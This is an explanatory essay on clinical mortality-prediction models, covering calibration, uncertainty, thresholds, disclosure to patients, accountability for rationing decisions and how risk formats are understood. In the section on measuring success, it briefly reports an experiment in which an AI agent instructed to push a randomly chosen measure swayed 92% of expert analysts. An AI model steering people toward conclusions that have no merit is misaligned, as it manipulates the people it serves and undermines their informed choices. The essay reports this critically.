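# Explaining Probabilistic Life-and-Death AI Decisions to the People They Affect

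## What is being explained, and to whom

Clinical prediction models are statistical or machine-learning systems that use facts such as age, diagnosis and blood test results to estimate a patient's probability of a medical event. Many estimate the probability of death. Doctors use these estimates when they discuss whether an operation or another round of chemotherapy is worth having. Hospitals can use them to decide whom to refer for end-of-life care, and transplant services build them into the formulas that rank people for organs. Patients may never hear that a model was used, and those who do get a number that is harder to interpret than it looks.

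The most common use of machine learning near the end of life is predicting death. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies, 51 of which predicted death or survival. Only 21 of the 121 had reached prospective testing or use in a clinic, which means far fewer patients have encountered these models than the volume of research suggests.

A Swedish prototype combines most of the parts of such a system. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) used the hospital records of 30,021 adults who had gone home after a first diagnosis of heart failure, 22% of whom died within a year. The model scores each patient's risk of dying from any cause in that year from 0 to 1. If a patient's health worsens, the system recommends home care if the score is high and ordinary readmission to hospital if it is low. A large language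 model then writes an explanation for the clinician. So far three clinicians have tried the system, on ten invented patients.

### What a 10% risk means for one person

One of the ten is a man of 86 with low blood oxygen and a score of 0.1. An individual risk estimate like this describes a group. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest that a doctor might explain it by saying how many of 100 people with the same characteristics the model predicts will be alive at the end of the period and how many will be dead. For this man, the figures are 90 alive and 10 dead, and nobody knows which group he will be in.

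The number also depends on which group someone puts him in. His risk is 22% among Swedes sent home after a first diagnosis of heart failure, but 10% among men with his age, oxygen level and blood tests. Neither figure is a mistake. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that truly individual risks do not exist, because every person belongs to countless groups and each choice of predictors picks out a different one.

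A survival probability can be useful to the person who hears it. Someone told they have a 50% chance of surviving the year has reasons to write a will or bring forward a visit that someone told 95% does not have, and those reasons hold whether or not the person survives. Post, Badea and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, come close to calling such a figure useless when they write that a one-year survival rate of 50% gives the patient no personalised insight into life expectancy, though they are right that it gives no date.

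### Calibration, uncertainty, thresholds and targets

A model is well calibrated when its predicted rates match the observed ones, so among people it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the event. A model can rank people in roughly the right order and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that rank people about equally well. QRISK2 is well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimates risk. If treatment starts at a 20% risk, QRISK2 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham selects 206. The extra 96 men would be told they are at high risk because the model overestimates it. Good calibration is not enough either, because a model that gave every patient in the Swedish study a risk of 22% would be well calibrated for the group but no help in choosing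 among its members.

An uncertainty interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far it could move with other data or another reasonable model. Riley and colleagues use the example of CRASH, an online tool for people with head injuries. For an invented 54-year-old patient, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval shows how precisely the data determine the 59%, which is separate from chance. Even if the 59% were exact, the patient would not know whether he would be one of the 59 in 100 who die or are severely disabled, or one of the other 41. In another of their examples, a model built on only 500 heart-attack patients gave one person a 24% risk of dying within 30 days, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

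Intervals of this sort usually cover only the uncertainty that comes from which patients happened to be in the data. Barreñada and colleagues tried to measure the other sources of uncertainty. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the method, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied them all to the same 100 women. When only the sample varied, and each sample held 10,000 patients, the estimates for a single woman typically spanned 4 percentage points. When everything varied, they spanned 39 points on average, and 99 for one woman. Yet the models performed well across the whole group. The large training samples were synthetic, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. Still, a narrow interval beside a patient's risk estimate can leave out most of the uncertainty.

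A decision threshold is the risk at which a system triggers an action. Setting one requires judging which mistake is worse. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain the arithmetic with ovarian tumours. Surgeons who operate extensively whenever the risk of cancer reaches 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. At a threshold of p, the ratio is (1 − p)/p. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40% for this decision, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one at the lowest threshold and up to 1.5 at the highest.

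The same trade-off appears in the Swedish test data, which contain 6,005 patients and 1,305 deaths. With the threshold at 0.10, the heart-failure model misses 92 of the deaths and raises 2,631 false alarms. At 0.20 it misses 283 and raises 1,515. The higher threshold therefore produces 1,116 fewer false alarms but misses 191 more deaths, and even then about six in ten of the people it flags survive the year. Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25 (0.24 in the version behind the worked examples) because that value gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who die with the share of deaths that the model flags. Van Calster and colleagues argue that thresholds need medical rather than statistical grounds, and of the 32 performance measures they examined, only F1 failed both of their main tests. A patient who asked why the threshold is 0.25 would get an answer unrelated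 to the harm either mistake would do her.

The prediction target is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and it may differ from what people care about. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) describe a widely used American algorithm that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Its cost predictions looked well calibrated for both Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because spending did not reflect need equally in the two groups.

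Zhang and Coston are mainly concerned with a less visible gap between target and purpose, which arises because recorded outcomes reflect the treatment people received. Patients who did well because they had intensive care look low-risk in the records, and a model that learns from those records may steer similar patients away from the care that worked. A woman weighing up surgery wants to know her risk with and without the operation. If the model learned from records in which surgeons operated on some women like her and not on others, it gives her a blend of the two risks that reflects surgeons' past decisions. Analysts can estimate the risk without treatment by using only untreated patients, provided that such patients exist for every type of case and that the records contain whatever led doctors to treat the others.

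### A person's own choice and a place in the queue

*One-year mortality of colorectal cancer patients*, a 2020 paper on a model for England and Wales, proposes using the same predictions both to give patients accurate prognoses, so that they and their clinicians can decide together, and to help prioritise patients for specialist palliative care. Software could calculate the risks during team meetings with no extra data entry, so nobody would have to mention the calculation to the patient. The lung-cancer model in *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026) is meant to help prioritise patients while hospital capacity remains short.

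When an estimate informs a choice about surgery, chemotherapy or dialysis, the patient can act on it and use her own risk threshold instead of the system's. The estimate alone does not determine which choice is right for her. Riley and colleagues imagine two men with the same estimated risk of prostate cancer, 0.5%, and the same uncertainty interval, 0.1% to 10%. One is 85 with several other illnesses and may reasonably decide against a biopsy, while the other is 40 and may ask for more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%.

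When a score ranks people for an intensive-care bed or, through an allocation formula, for a donor organ, a patient cannot apply a personal threshold. Even if her risk is estimated perfectly and she understands it perfectly, she will go without if enough others rank above her. Changing the weights to move her up would move someone else down. She can only accept the ranking or challenge it on the ground that the rule is wrong or that someone applied it wrongly to her. Her own number is of limited use for this, because she needs to know what the rule is meant to achieve and how it ranks people.

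The heart-failure prototype belongs partly to each situation. The choice between home care and hospital sounds like the patient's own, and the clinicians on the project gave weight to her quality of life. But they also gave weight to the health service's spending, and Yu and colleagues suggest that policymakers could use the framework to plan the distribution of hospital beds and home care. Telling a patient only that home care would suit her therefore leaves out part of the reason.

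### What there is to disclose

There are at least six things that an institution could tell a person about a decision of this kind. For the man of 86 they would come to something like this:

| What can be disclosed | In the heart-failure prototype |
|---|---|
| That a model was used | A machine-learning model reads his hospital record, and its score leads to the recommendation |
| His number | A 10% risk of dying within a year |
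| Its uncertainty | No interval in the published example, only generated text that calls the low-risk label "highly reliable" |
| The reasons | Across all patients, age, other illnesses and oxygen level influence the score most |
| The objective and the weights | The target is death within a year; the weights cover quality of life and the cost to the health service |
| Error rates at the threshold | At 0.20, close to the one in use, the model misses 283 of 1,305 deaths and raises 1,515 false alarms |

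Hospitals could give him any of these without the others, and the weights may be the most revealing. On the quality-of-life scale, where lower is better, home care always counts as −1.0. If the patient survives the year, the system adds a penalty of 0.5 for the mistaken prediction, which leaves −0.5. Hospital care counts as 0 for a patient who survives and +1.0 for one who dies. Home care therefore scores better whether the patient lives or dies, and the weights for health-service costs follow the same pattern. Taken literally, the weights favor home care for every patient, whatever the risk of death. Yu and colleagues offer them only as an illustration, but the prototype advises the 86-year-old man to stay with hospital care, and anyone who saw the weights and the threshold side by side could ask why.

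### What counts as success

Comprehension is the easiest outcome to test, by asking the person to repeat the risk or work out how many people in 100 it means. Formats such as counts and icon arrays are meant to make this easier. Trust in the professional and trust in the software have to be measured separately, since a patient may trust her surgeon but not the surgeon's software. Decisional conflict is the feeling of being unsure which option to take, too poorly informed to choose, or unclear about what matters most, and it arises mainly where the choice is the person's own. Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard a decision, or the body that made it, as rightful and worth accepting even when they dislike the result. Researchers have to separate it from outcome favourability, which is whether the decision went the person's way. The last outcome, successful challenge, is whether anyone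 who questioned a decision got it reviewed and changed.

There is no reason to expect these to rise together. A patient who understands that her estimate comes from a small study may rightly trust it less. Decisional conflict may fall because a firm recommendation led her to stop thinking about the decision. A hospital that receives no challenges may be making good decisions, or its patients may not know there is anything to challenge.

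People can also become more accepting of a decision without understanding it any better. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert data analysts worked with an AI agent instructed to favour a randomly chosen outcome measure, and 92% of them chose that measure. Because the measure was chosen at random, its merits cannot explain such agreement. The participants were analysts, not patients, but there is little reason to think that a frightened layperson would be harder to influence.

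The explanations in the Swedish prototype support the same conclusion. For the 86-year-old man, the generated text attributes the benefit of the recommendation to savings from "avoiding unnecessary home care". In the weights, the savings come from home care itself, so the explanation reverses the calculation. Two specialists who had no part in developing the system nonetheless received the explanations well on the whole and expressed confidence about using them. A clinician from the project, checking for accuracy, gave 4.2 out of 5 to the passages on how certain the prediction is, but only 2.1 to those on costs and 1.7 to those on avoiding future risks. Three reviewers answering different questions cannot establish a general effect. No patients took part, although the specialists were asked whether they would use the explanations when talking to patients and families.

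Perceived legitimacy is a matter of people's attitudes, which a survey can measure. Whether a decision is justified depends on whether the target fits the purpose, the data support the estimate, the weights are defensible, and someone applied the rule correctly. The American algorithm that predicted costs could have come with a clear and courteous explanation, including a true statement that its cost predictions looked well calibrated for Black and White patients. Most patients might well have accepted that explanation, but the sicker patients would still have been missing out on care. Conversely, a family that loses a transplant under a sound, correctly applied rule may never regard the decision as legitimate.

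## Four views of what affected people should be told

People who agree that patients should be told something about these predictions disagree about what to tell them. Some want doctors to give patients the numbers, including how uncertain they are. Clinicians often prefer a conversation in which the patient decides how much to hear. Researchers who study how health services ration care tend to want the reasons for decisions published. Critics of predictive algorithms argue that information is not enough unless people also have a say in the algorithm's objective and a way to appeal decisions.

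### Tell people the numbers and how uncertain they are

The case for giving patients the numbers starts from informed consent. *Navigating patients' refusal of information in clinical practice* (Lindberg, 2026) sets out the usual account, on which a patient's consent counts only if she has the information a reasonable person would need or want, including the foreseeable outcomes of treatment. The outcomes of treating a serious illness are rarely certain, so foreseeing them means having some idea of how likely they are. If a doctor has an estimate and withholds it, the patient knows less than the doctor about a choice whose results she has to live with.

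A recommendation given alone can also hide how close the decision was. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would want a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The model's equation gives 5.1%, so he should have the biopsy. But when the calculation accounts for uncertainty in the equation, his average risk is 4.7%, so he should not. He cannot know from the recommendation alone that it depended on which calculation was used. If he hears that his risk is about 5% and could easily be a little higher or lower, he may reasonably decide based on something else, such as how much he dreads the procedure.

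Uncertainty also varies between patients. Predictions are usually less certain for people with uncommon combinations of characteristics, because the training data contain few others like them. Riley and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy in which a model's predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. Two patients could therefore receive the same estimate even though one estimate is much less certain, and they would need the intervals to see this.

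Riley and colleagues consulted several patient and public groups, and members of one said they would generally want to know the uncertainty in their own prediction. Another group focused on Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer that mostly affects children and young adults. One of its members recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a "70% chance of survival", and now wondered how reliable that figure was. This member thought that an interval around the figure might have led to different treatment, and would have let the family weigh the treatment's effectiveness against its side effects. They also called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that predictive models are uncertain. Riley and colleagues summarize the duty as providing everything known about a model and its performance, including its uncertainty, to patients who request it.

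The speaker accepted that some patients and parents would not want the extra information. People who join such groups have probably thought harder about prediction than most patients, so their statements are better evidence that some people want this information than of how many do. But an argument from consent does not depend on most patients wanting it. If even one patient wants to know how good the estimate is, it is hard to justify her doctor's refusing to tell her.

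An obvious objection to disclosure is that the truth can hurt. Post and colleagues score the effects of telling someone that death is imminent, using the method of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they produce. On a scale from −1 to 1, they put the intensity of the effect at −0.9. They put its duration at 0, because the anxiety and whatever good comes from knowing the truth both last until death. The scores are only illustrative, and adding them up would not make sense. Saying nothing may spare a patient the distress, but Post and colleagues think it more likely that she will get sicker without understanding why and lose trust in her doctor. Following a later philosopher, G. E. Moore, they also treat truth as valuable apart from any pleasure it brings. Someone who holds that view can accept that disclosure makes patients unhappier and still think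 doctors owe it to them.

### Let the patient decide how much to hear

For *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 trainee family doctors in Canada about an imaginary AI tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. The trainees were broadly receptive. Several struggled to answer when patients asked how long they had, and one thought a firm date would help patient, family and doctor prepare together. But all wanted patients to decide whether the tool was used. One said it "has to be the patient's choice if they wanted to know". Another imagined someone trying to enjoy the time left with family while a "ticking clock" ran in the back of her mind.

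More accurate models would not answer this objection, because the trainees were discussing a tool that was assumed to be accurate, and accuracy makes the clock worse.

A number may also not be what the patient wants to know. Someone who asks how long she has left may mainly want to know whether she will be well enough to travel in the spring. Some of the trainees thought that forecasts of pain or breathlessness would be more useful than a survival time, and Postill and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients value time alive at home more than time alive as such. Staff can misread a number too. *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* reports that one interview participant feared a high predicted risk would amount to a "death sentence", because staff would take it as a reason not to bother with treatment.

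Postill and colleagues conclude that a survival model should run only when a clinician asks for it, give a range instead of an exact number of weeks, and prompt the doctor to find out whether the patient wants the information before passing it on.

Others go further and defend a right not to know. The European Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, adopted in 1997, entitles people to any information collected about their health but also requires others to respect a wish not to have it. Lindberg collects three reasons for such a right. Forcing information on someone invades her privacy, much as an unwanted physical intervention would, and it may cause suffering. Patients' right to run their own lives should also include choosing what to know, particularly as more information does not always help people choose what they would prefer. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*,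 which concerns an aggressive brain cancer, suggests that a patient who declines the information can appoint a relative to hear the prognosis and make decisions for her. Doctors should then check from time to time that she still feels the same way.

Critics of the right not to know also appeal to autonomy. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, trace the dispute to two meanings of the word. If autonomy means doing what one wants, a patient who does not want to know should not be told. If it means a duty to govern one's own life, she seems to be neglecting that duty. They conclude that neither meaning supports an unlimited right or a complete rejection of it. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, suggests that a patient may have an obligation to find out if her avoidable ignorance will place greater demands on a public health service. That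 obligation would not by itself entitle her doctor to tell her against her will, because there is good reason to protect patients' control over what they hear, even when some of them use it badly.

The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that a person needs to know something about the information before she can sensibly refuse it. Lindberg gives the example of Martha, an invented patient of 76 who has been on dialysis for five years, has heart failure and severe pain, and probably has no more than a year to live. Whenever staff raise her future, she cuts them off: "I don't want to know anything! You decide what to do!" She may have thought this through, or she may believe that she will die tomorrow in agony, in which case the truth would be a relief. She might want to hear that she could have dialysis less often, but not that she is close to death. Her wishes may change as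 she gets sicker, but if staff keep asking, she may give in out of weariness. Some doctors recommend the gentle opening "How much do you want to know?", but even that is hard to answer for someone who doesn't know what there is to know.

Part of the difficulty goes away if patients can learn that an estimate exists without learning what it is. A doctor could tell Martha that the hospital can estimate how people in her condition fare over the next year, and ask whether she wants to talk about it. The question may frighten her. But if nobody mentions the estimate, her right not to know is no different from not being asked, because she can neither request the estimate nor decline it.

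Defenders of the right not to know disagree about what to do when a patient hasn't said what she wants. Some say the right applies only after she claims it, because doctors otherwise have a duty to inform. Others think anyone who volunteers distressing information needs a good reason, such as an available treatment. The disagreement used to matter mainly in genetics, where a test on one person can reveal a relative's risk. A hospital that automatically calculates every patient's risk of death will have estimates for many patients who have never said whether they want them.

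### Publish the reasons

A conversation at the patient's pace is less helpful when a score determines who gets an intensive-care bed. The patient who doesn't get it will want to know why the other person came first, and she is owed the same as every other patient.

Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, starts from a failure. Several countries set up national commissions to state the principles by which their health services should ration care, and the principles proved too general to settle actual cases. He thinks this was to be expected. Reasonable people disagree about how much priority to give the worst off, and about whether small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to a few. They may find it easier to agree on a fair process. With James Sabin, Daniels proposed a framework called accountability for reasonableness. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies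 to Make Health Policy?* lists its four conditions:

- **Publicity.** The institution makes the reasons for its decisions public.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people can recognise as relevant to meeting health needs fairly. Daniels describes fair-minded people as those who seek terms of cooperation they can justify to one another.
- **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge a decision, and the institution can change it.
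- **Enforcement.** Regulation ensures that the institution keeps to the other conditions.

A decision that meets these conditions can be legitimate without being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares such a decision to the verdict in a fair trial, which people can accept as properly reached even if they think the jury got it wrong. Likewise, a family could believe a hospital should have given their father the last bed, and still accept that it had the authority to decide otherwise and decided properly.

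None of this obviously requires the hospital to publish its model. Transparency of rationale means publishing the reasons for a decision without the full process or figures behind it, and some defenders argue that this would serve the public better than complete openness. Few people could understand the source code or training data, and the important documents would be hard to find among the rest. Officials who have to deliberate in public may avoid asking the basic questions they most need to ask about a technology they do not understand. Decisions are also usually messier than people imagine, so watching one being made may destroy confidence in a good result. A short justification avoids much of this. The hospital could tell the family that it gave the bed to the patient whom intensive care was most likely to save, name the person responsible and explain how to appeal. The family can judge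 whether that is a good reason without knowing how the model weighs blood pressure.

Experiments on the transparency of life-and-death trade-offs can test whether publishing reasons leads people to accept rationing. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, Daniels and Sabin expect affected people to find decisions more acceptable when they can see the reasons. But Daniels also writes that there must be "no secrets where justice is involved", because people should not have to accept decisions about their well-being without knowing the grounds. Evidence that publishing reasons makes people angrier would weaken the case for publishing them to gain acceptance, but not this argument from justice.

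The main weakness of publishing only reasons is that an institution can come up with respectable ones after it has decided. Defenders reply, plausibly, that officials decide more carefully when they know they will have to justify the decision. Yet the Swedish heart-failure system's explanation of the savings was relevant but false, and a reader who saw only the explanation could not have noticed. Fair-minded people can assess the reasons they are given, but they need more information to tell whether the decision was actually based on them.

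### Give people a say over the objective and a way to appeal

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticize "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential ones to study closely. One is the American algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care. Others help decide whether to release defendants before trial, investigate families for child abuse or sell someone life insurance.

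They make seven objections:

1. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The target that developers can measure is seldom quite the thing that matters.
3. The training data differ from the setting where the system will operate.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
5. Errors fall unevenly on different groups, and technical adjustments cannot fix this.
6. Giving people an adequate way to contest decisions uses up the promised savings.
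7. People change their behaviour to suit the measure.

Developers win acceptance for these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that the objections undermine all three promises, so we should presume any such system illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. At present, outsiders usually have to prove that a system does harm.

On this view, telling people more cannot fix a bad objective. The cost algorithm's figures would have measured the wrong thing, however precise they were. Choosing a target is a policy decision, and Wang and colleagues point out that public agencies often leave it to a developer when they buy a system, without realizing it.

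The fifth objection includes a choice that more data cannot settle. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a risk of death of either 80% or 20%, and flags those at 80%. In one group of 1,000 people, half are at high risk. The model wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people who survive, or 20%. In another group of 1,000, only 200 are at high risk, and the model wrongly flags 40 of the 680 survivors, or about 6%. The estimates mean the same thing in both groups, yet survivors in the first are more than three times as likely to be flagged. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a calibrated model cannot in general also equalise these false alarm rates. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and Wang and colleagues complain that developers rarely ask the people the system will affect.

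Wang and colleagues argue that people who appeal need an explanation of the decision, access to the data about them, details of the model and an accessible way to have mistakes reviewed and corrected. Without the explanation, the rest can be useless. They imagine an American state that refuses driving licences to teenagers whom a model classifies as risky. The teenagers can appeal, but they don't know why they were refused, so they have nothing to argue against. The paper also cites a real failure, the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and the government eventually resigned. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to offer adequate ways to contest a decision. They treat the burden of providing those ways as a reason against predictive optimization. A hospital might instead regard it as a necessary part of using a model to make decisions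 about life and death.

They also suggest replacements, including simpler models, broad priority categories and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Allocating intensive-care beds by lottery would at least be honest when the model cannot really distinguish between two patients, although it sounds callous.

It is less clear how far this argument applies to medicine. Wang and colleagues have concrete evidence for only two of their seven objections in the case of the cost algorithm, and for none in the case of life insurance. The rest of their evidence is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute partly to secrecy and a lack of research. Their objection about unpredictability concerns social outcomes such as crime, not medical ones such as death from heart failure. The same four researchers make a similar concession about organ allocation. In *Does the UK's liver transplant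 matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues find it at least plausible that a complex algorithm is justified, since health outcomes are more predictable than crime and someone must quickly choose among many people with good claims. They object to the algorithm's particular target and the lack of an appeals process. They also think the public should decide democratically whether to maximise the total benefit from donated organs, instead of adopting that goal by default because it is easy to calculate.

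### Where the views are compatible

The view that people should be given numbers and the view that they should set the pace are more similar than they sound. Riley and colleagues want models to report their uncertainty but explicitly do not recommend that doctors pass it on to every patient. The patients in *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* claimed both a right to know about any analysis of their health data and a right not to know. *From bedside to bench* recommends asking patients early on whether, when and how they want to hear about predicted risks. That would satisfy most people on both sides, though they would still disagree about patients who give no answer.

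Publishing reasons and allowing appeals are also compatible, since accountability for reasonableness includes both. Daniels even considers who sits on the committee, noting that in a study of decisions about new medical technologies, the single lay member of a heart committee was less effective than the three lay members of a cancer committee. The real difference is that Daniels starts by assuming that a health service must set limits and asks it to justify them, while Wang and colleagues start by asking whether the institution should be making the decision by prediction at all.

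What people should be told also depends on who makes the decision. Wang and colleagues say that their criticisms apply less strongly when a person uses a score as one factor among several. A patient considering chemotherapy might use an estimate this way. She hardly needs an appeals panel, because she can disregard the model. The published rule and the appeal matter more for a patient waiting for a transplant. If the hospital then offers her an organ, she has to decide whether to accept it, so she needs to know her chances with and without it.

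A patient in a queue may exercise her right not to know her score, but the score will still be used to rank her, and a mistake in it will go uncorrected unless somebody checks it for her. Her wish not to know also does not justify withholding the ranking rule from everyone else.

Some conflicts remain. A short reason may be enough for someone who wants to understand a refusal, but not for someone who wants to overturn it. If a hospital says only that other patients were likely to benefit more, nobody outside can discover that it entered the wrong blood result. Taking appeals seriously therefore means disclosing more of the figures, at least to the person concerned, than a defender of short justifications might like.

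Other disagreements depend on facts. Giving people numbers does little for consent if they cannot understand them, and doctors will be reluctant to mention uncertainty if it makes patients trust them less. Those who would let patients set the pace of disclosure need to know whether hearing the truth does lasting harm, and whether people who hear it make choices that suit them better. Those who hope published reasons will win acceptance need to know how people react when the reason is that one life counted for less than another, or that saving a life cost too much. If disclosure is meant to protect people from bad decisions, it matters whether anyone has used it to get a decision changed.

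## Which ways of showing a risk people understand

Imagine that a hospital runs an AI alert on 1,000 patients with a serious chronic illness. One of them learns that it has flagged her as being at high risk of dying within a year, and she wants to know how high. The hospital can offer her three figures:

- 5% of the patients die within a year.
- The alert flags 80% of the patients who die.
- The alert also flags 20% of the patients who survive.

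It is tempting to answer that her risk is 80%. In fact it is about 17%.

The 80% is the probability that the alert flags a patient, given that she will die. What she wants is the probability that she will die, given that the alert has flagged her. Both are conditional probabilities and they sound alike, but getting from one to the other takes Bayes' theorem, which also uses the 5% who die (the base rate) and the 20% of survivors whom the alert flags by mistake:

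(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 0.17

Only 5% of people die, so survivors outnumber the dying by 19 to 1, and a fifth of the survivors is a much bigger group than four-fifths of the dying. A reader who overlooks the 5% can't see this.

Here are the same facts as counts. Of the 1,000 patients, 50 die within a year, and the alert flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 who survive. In total, the alert flags 230 patients, and 40 of them (about 17%) die within a year.

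Counts like these are called natural frequencies. They all come from one group of patients, so they already include the base rate, and the reader only has to add 40 and 190. Counts from separate groups leave out the base rate. If the hospital said that the alert flags 80 of every 100 patients who die and 20 of every 100 who survive, someone who added those counts would repeat the original mistake and conclude that 80 of every 100 flagged patients die.

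The counts also show that the alert has some value. Of the 770 patients it doesn't flag, 10 die, or about 1.3%. The flagged woman will probably survive the year, but her risk of dying is about 13 times that of an unflagged patient.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Now suppose the hospital worries about the 10 deaths that the alert missed and lowers the threshold.

| Of 1,000 patients | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
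|---|---|---|
| Deaths the alert flags | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Deaths it misses | 10 | 5 |
| Survivors it flags (false alarms) | 190 of 950 | 380 of 950 |
| Flagged patients who die | 40 of 230 (17%) | 45 of 425 (11%) |

The alert now catches 90% of deaths instead of 80%, and flags 40% of survivors instead of 20%. Counted in patients, the hospital has accepted 190 more false alarms to catch 5 more deaths, or 38 false alarms for each extra death caught. The percentages make this ratio look like two to one because they are shares of different groups, and far more patients survive than die. Saying that the change halves the missed deaths and doubles the false alarms is also accurate, but it makes the two effects sound equal and leaves out how many patients are involved.

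The change adds 195 patients to the list, and 5 of them die. Their risk is about 2.6%, lower than the 5% for the whole group, so the hospital is now telling people they are at high risk when they are safer than the average patient. That might be acceptable if a flag leads only to an offer of a longer appointment, but it would be much harder to defend if staff took the flag as a reason to hold back treatment. Patients can see from the counts that the hospital flags 5 more people who die and 190 more who survive, but they can't tell from the counts whether it is worse to miss someone who dies or to flag someone who survives.

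### Most people still get the sum wrong

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, set out to reconcile twenty years of experiments that give people the same kind of problem in conditional probabilities and in natural frequencies. According to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, the meta-analysis found that 4% of people solve the problem in probabilities and 24% in natural frequencies.

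A sixfold improvement is large for a change of wording, but about three in four people still failed with the easier version, where the hardest step is one addition. Weber and colleagues studied people's mistakes and found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities instead of calculating with them, and then got stuck.

Natural frequencies also help some people more than others. In *Numeracy frequency and Bayesian reasoning*, college students each solved one problem in probabilities and another in natural frequencies, and the natural frequencies helped mainly the more numerate students. Patients who find numbers hardest may gain least from the format meant to help them.

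These experiments test whether people can work out the answer themselves, but patients don't have to. The hospital can do the calculation and tell the woman that 40 of the 230 flagged patients die. The failure rate matters more when nobody has done the calculation for her. If a hospital publishes only the share of deaths and the share of survivors that its alert flags, the figures are accurate, but most readers could not work out from them how likely a flagged patient is to die.

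### Percentages or counts for a single risk

The evidence that "17 in 100" is always clearer than "17%" is much weaker than the evidence for natural frequencies. The success of natural frequencies has encouraged this broader belief, and some writers add to the confusion by calling any count out of 100 a natural frequency, even when there is no base rate to overlook.

The largest review of the question is Making Numbers Meaningful, an American project that collected experiments on how to present health numbers to patients and the public. It covers research up to 2020. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) covers 1,119 findings about probabilities from 316 papers. The reviewers sorted the findings by what readers had to do with the numbers, because a format that helps someone remember a risk may not help them compare two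 risks. They graded the evidence for a conclusion as strong when credible findings agreed, even if the effect was small, and sometimes when there were only two findings.

The table gives some results from three papers. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers remembering and using single risks. *Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers how large a risk seems. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers differences between risks. An icon array is a grid of small figures, some of them coloured to show how many people out of the total have the outcome.

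| What readers had to do | Formats compared | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how large a risk is | Percentages and counts out of 100 or 1,000 | No difference | Strong |
| Judge how large a risk is | "1 in X" and the other number formats | "1 in X" seems larger | Strong |
| Judge how large a risk is | Coloured figures alone and a full icon array | Coloured figures alone seem larger | Strong |
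| Find or remember a risk | Percentages, counts and "1 in X" | Findings conflict | Insufficient |
| Remember a risk | Icon arrays of human figures and of blocks | Human figures are easier | Strong |
| Pick the larger risk | Counts out of 100 or 1,000 and "1 in X" | Counts may be easier | Weak |
| Pick the larger risk | Icon arrays with coloured figures grouped and scattered | Grouped figures are easier | Moderate |
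| Calculate with the difference between risks | Counts out of 100 or 1,000 and percentages or "1 in X" | Counts are easier | Strong |
| Calculate with the difference between risks | Numbers with and without a graphic | Adding a graphic helps | Strong |

A percentage and a count out of 100 seem to work about equally well for a patient who has one number to take in. In one memory experiment, people recalled pairs of counts slightly better than pairs of percentages, and in another they did better with percentages. Counts are a better choice when the patient has to calculate with two risks, such as her chances with and without an operation. But in a large experiment that Benda and colleagues rate highly, people answered questions about differences between drugs better when a table gave percentages.

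The evidence is stronger for using the same denominator throughout. People can easily compare "10 in 1,000" with "4 in 1,000". With "1 in 100" and "1 in 250", the smaller risk has the larger denominator, which can be confusing. The "1 in X" format also makes a risk seem bigger. Sixteen findings show this effect and six do not. Our patient might be more alarmed to hear "1 in 6" than "17%", though the two are practically the same.

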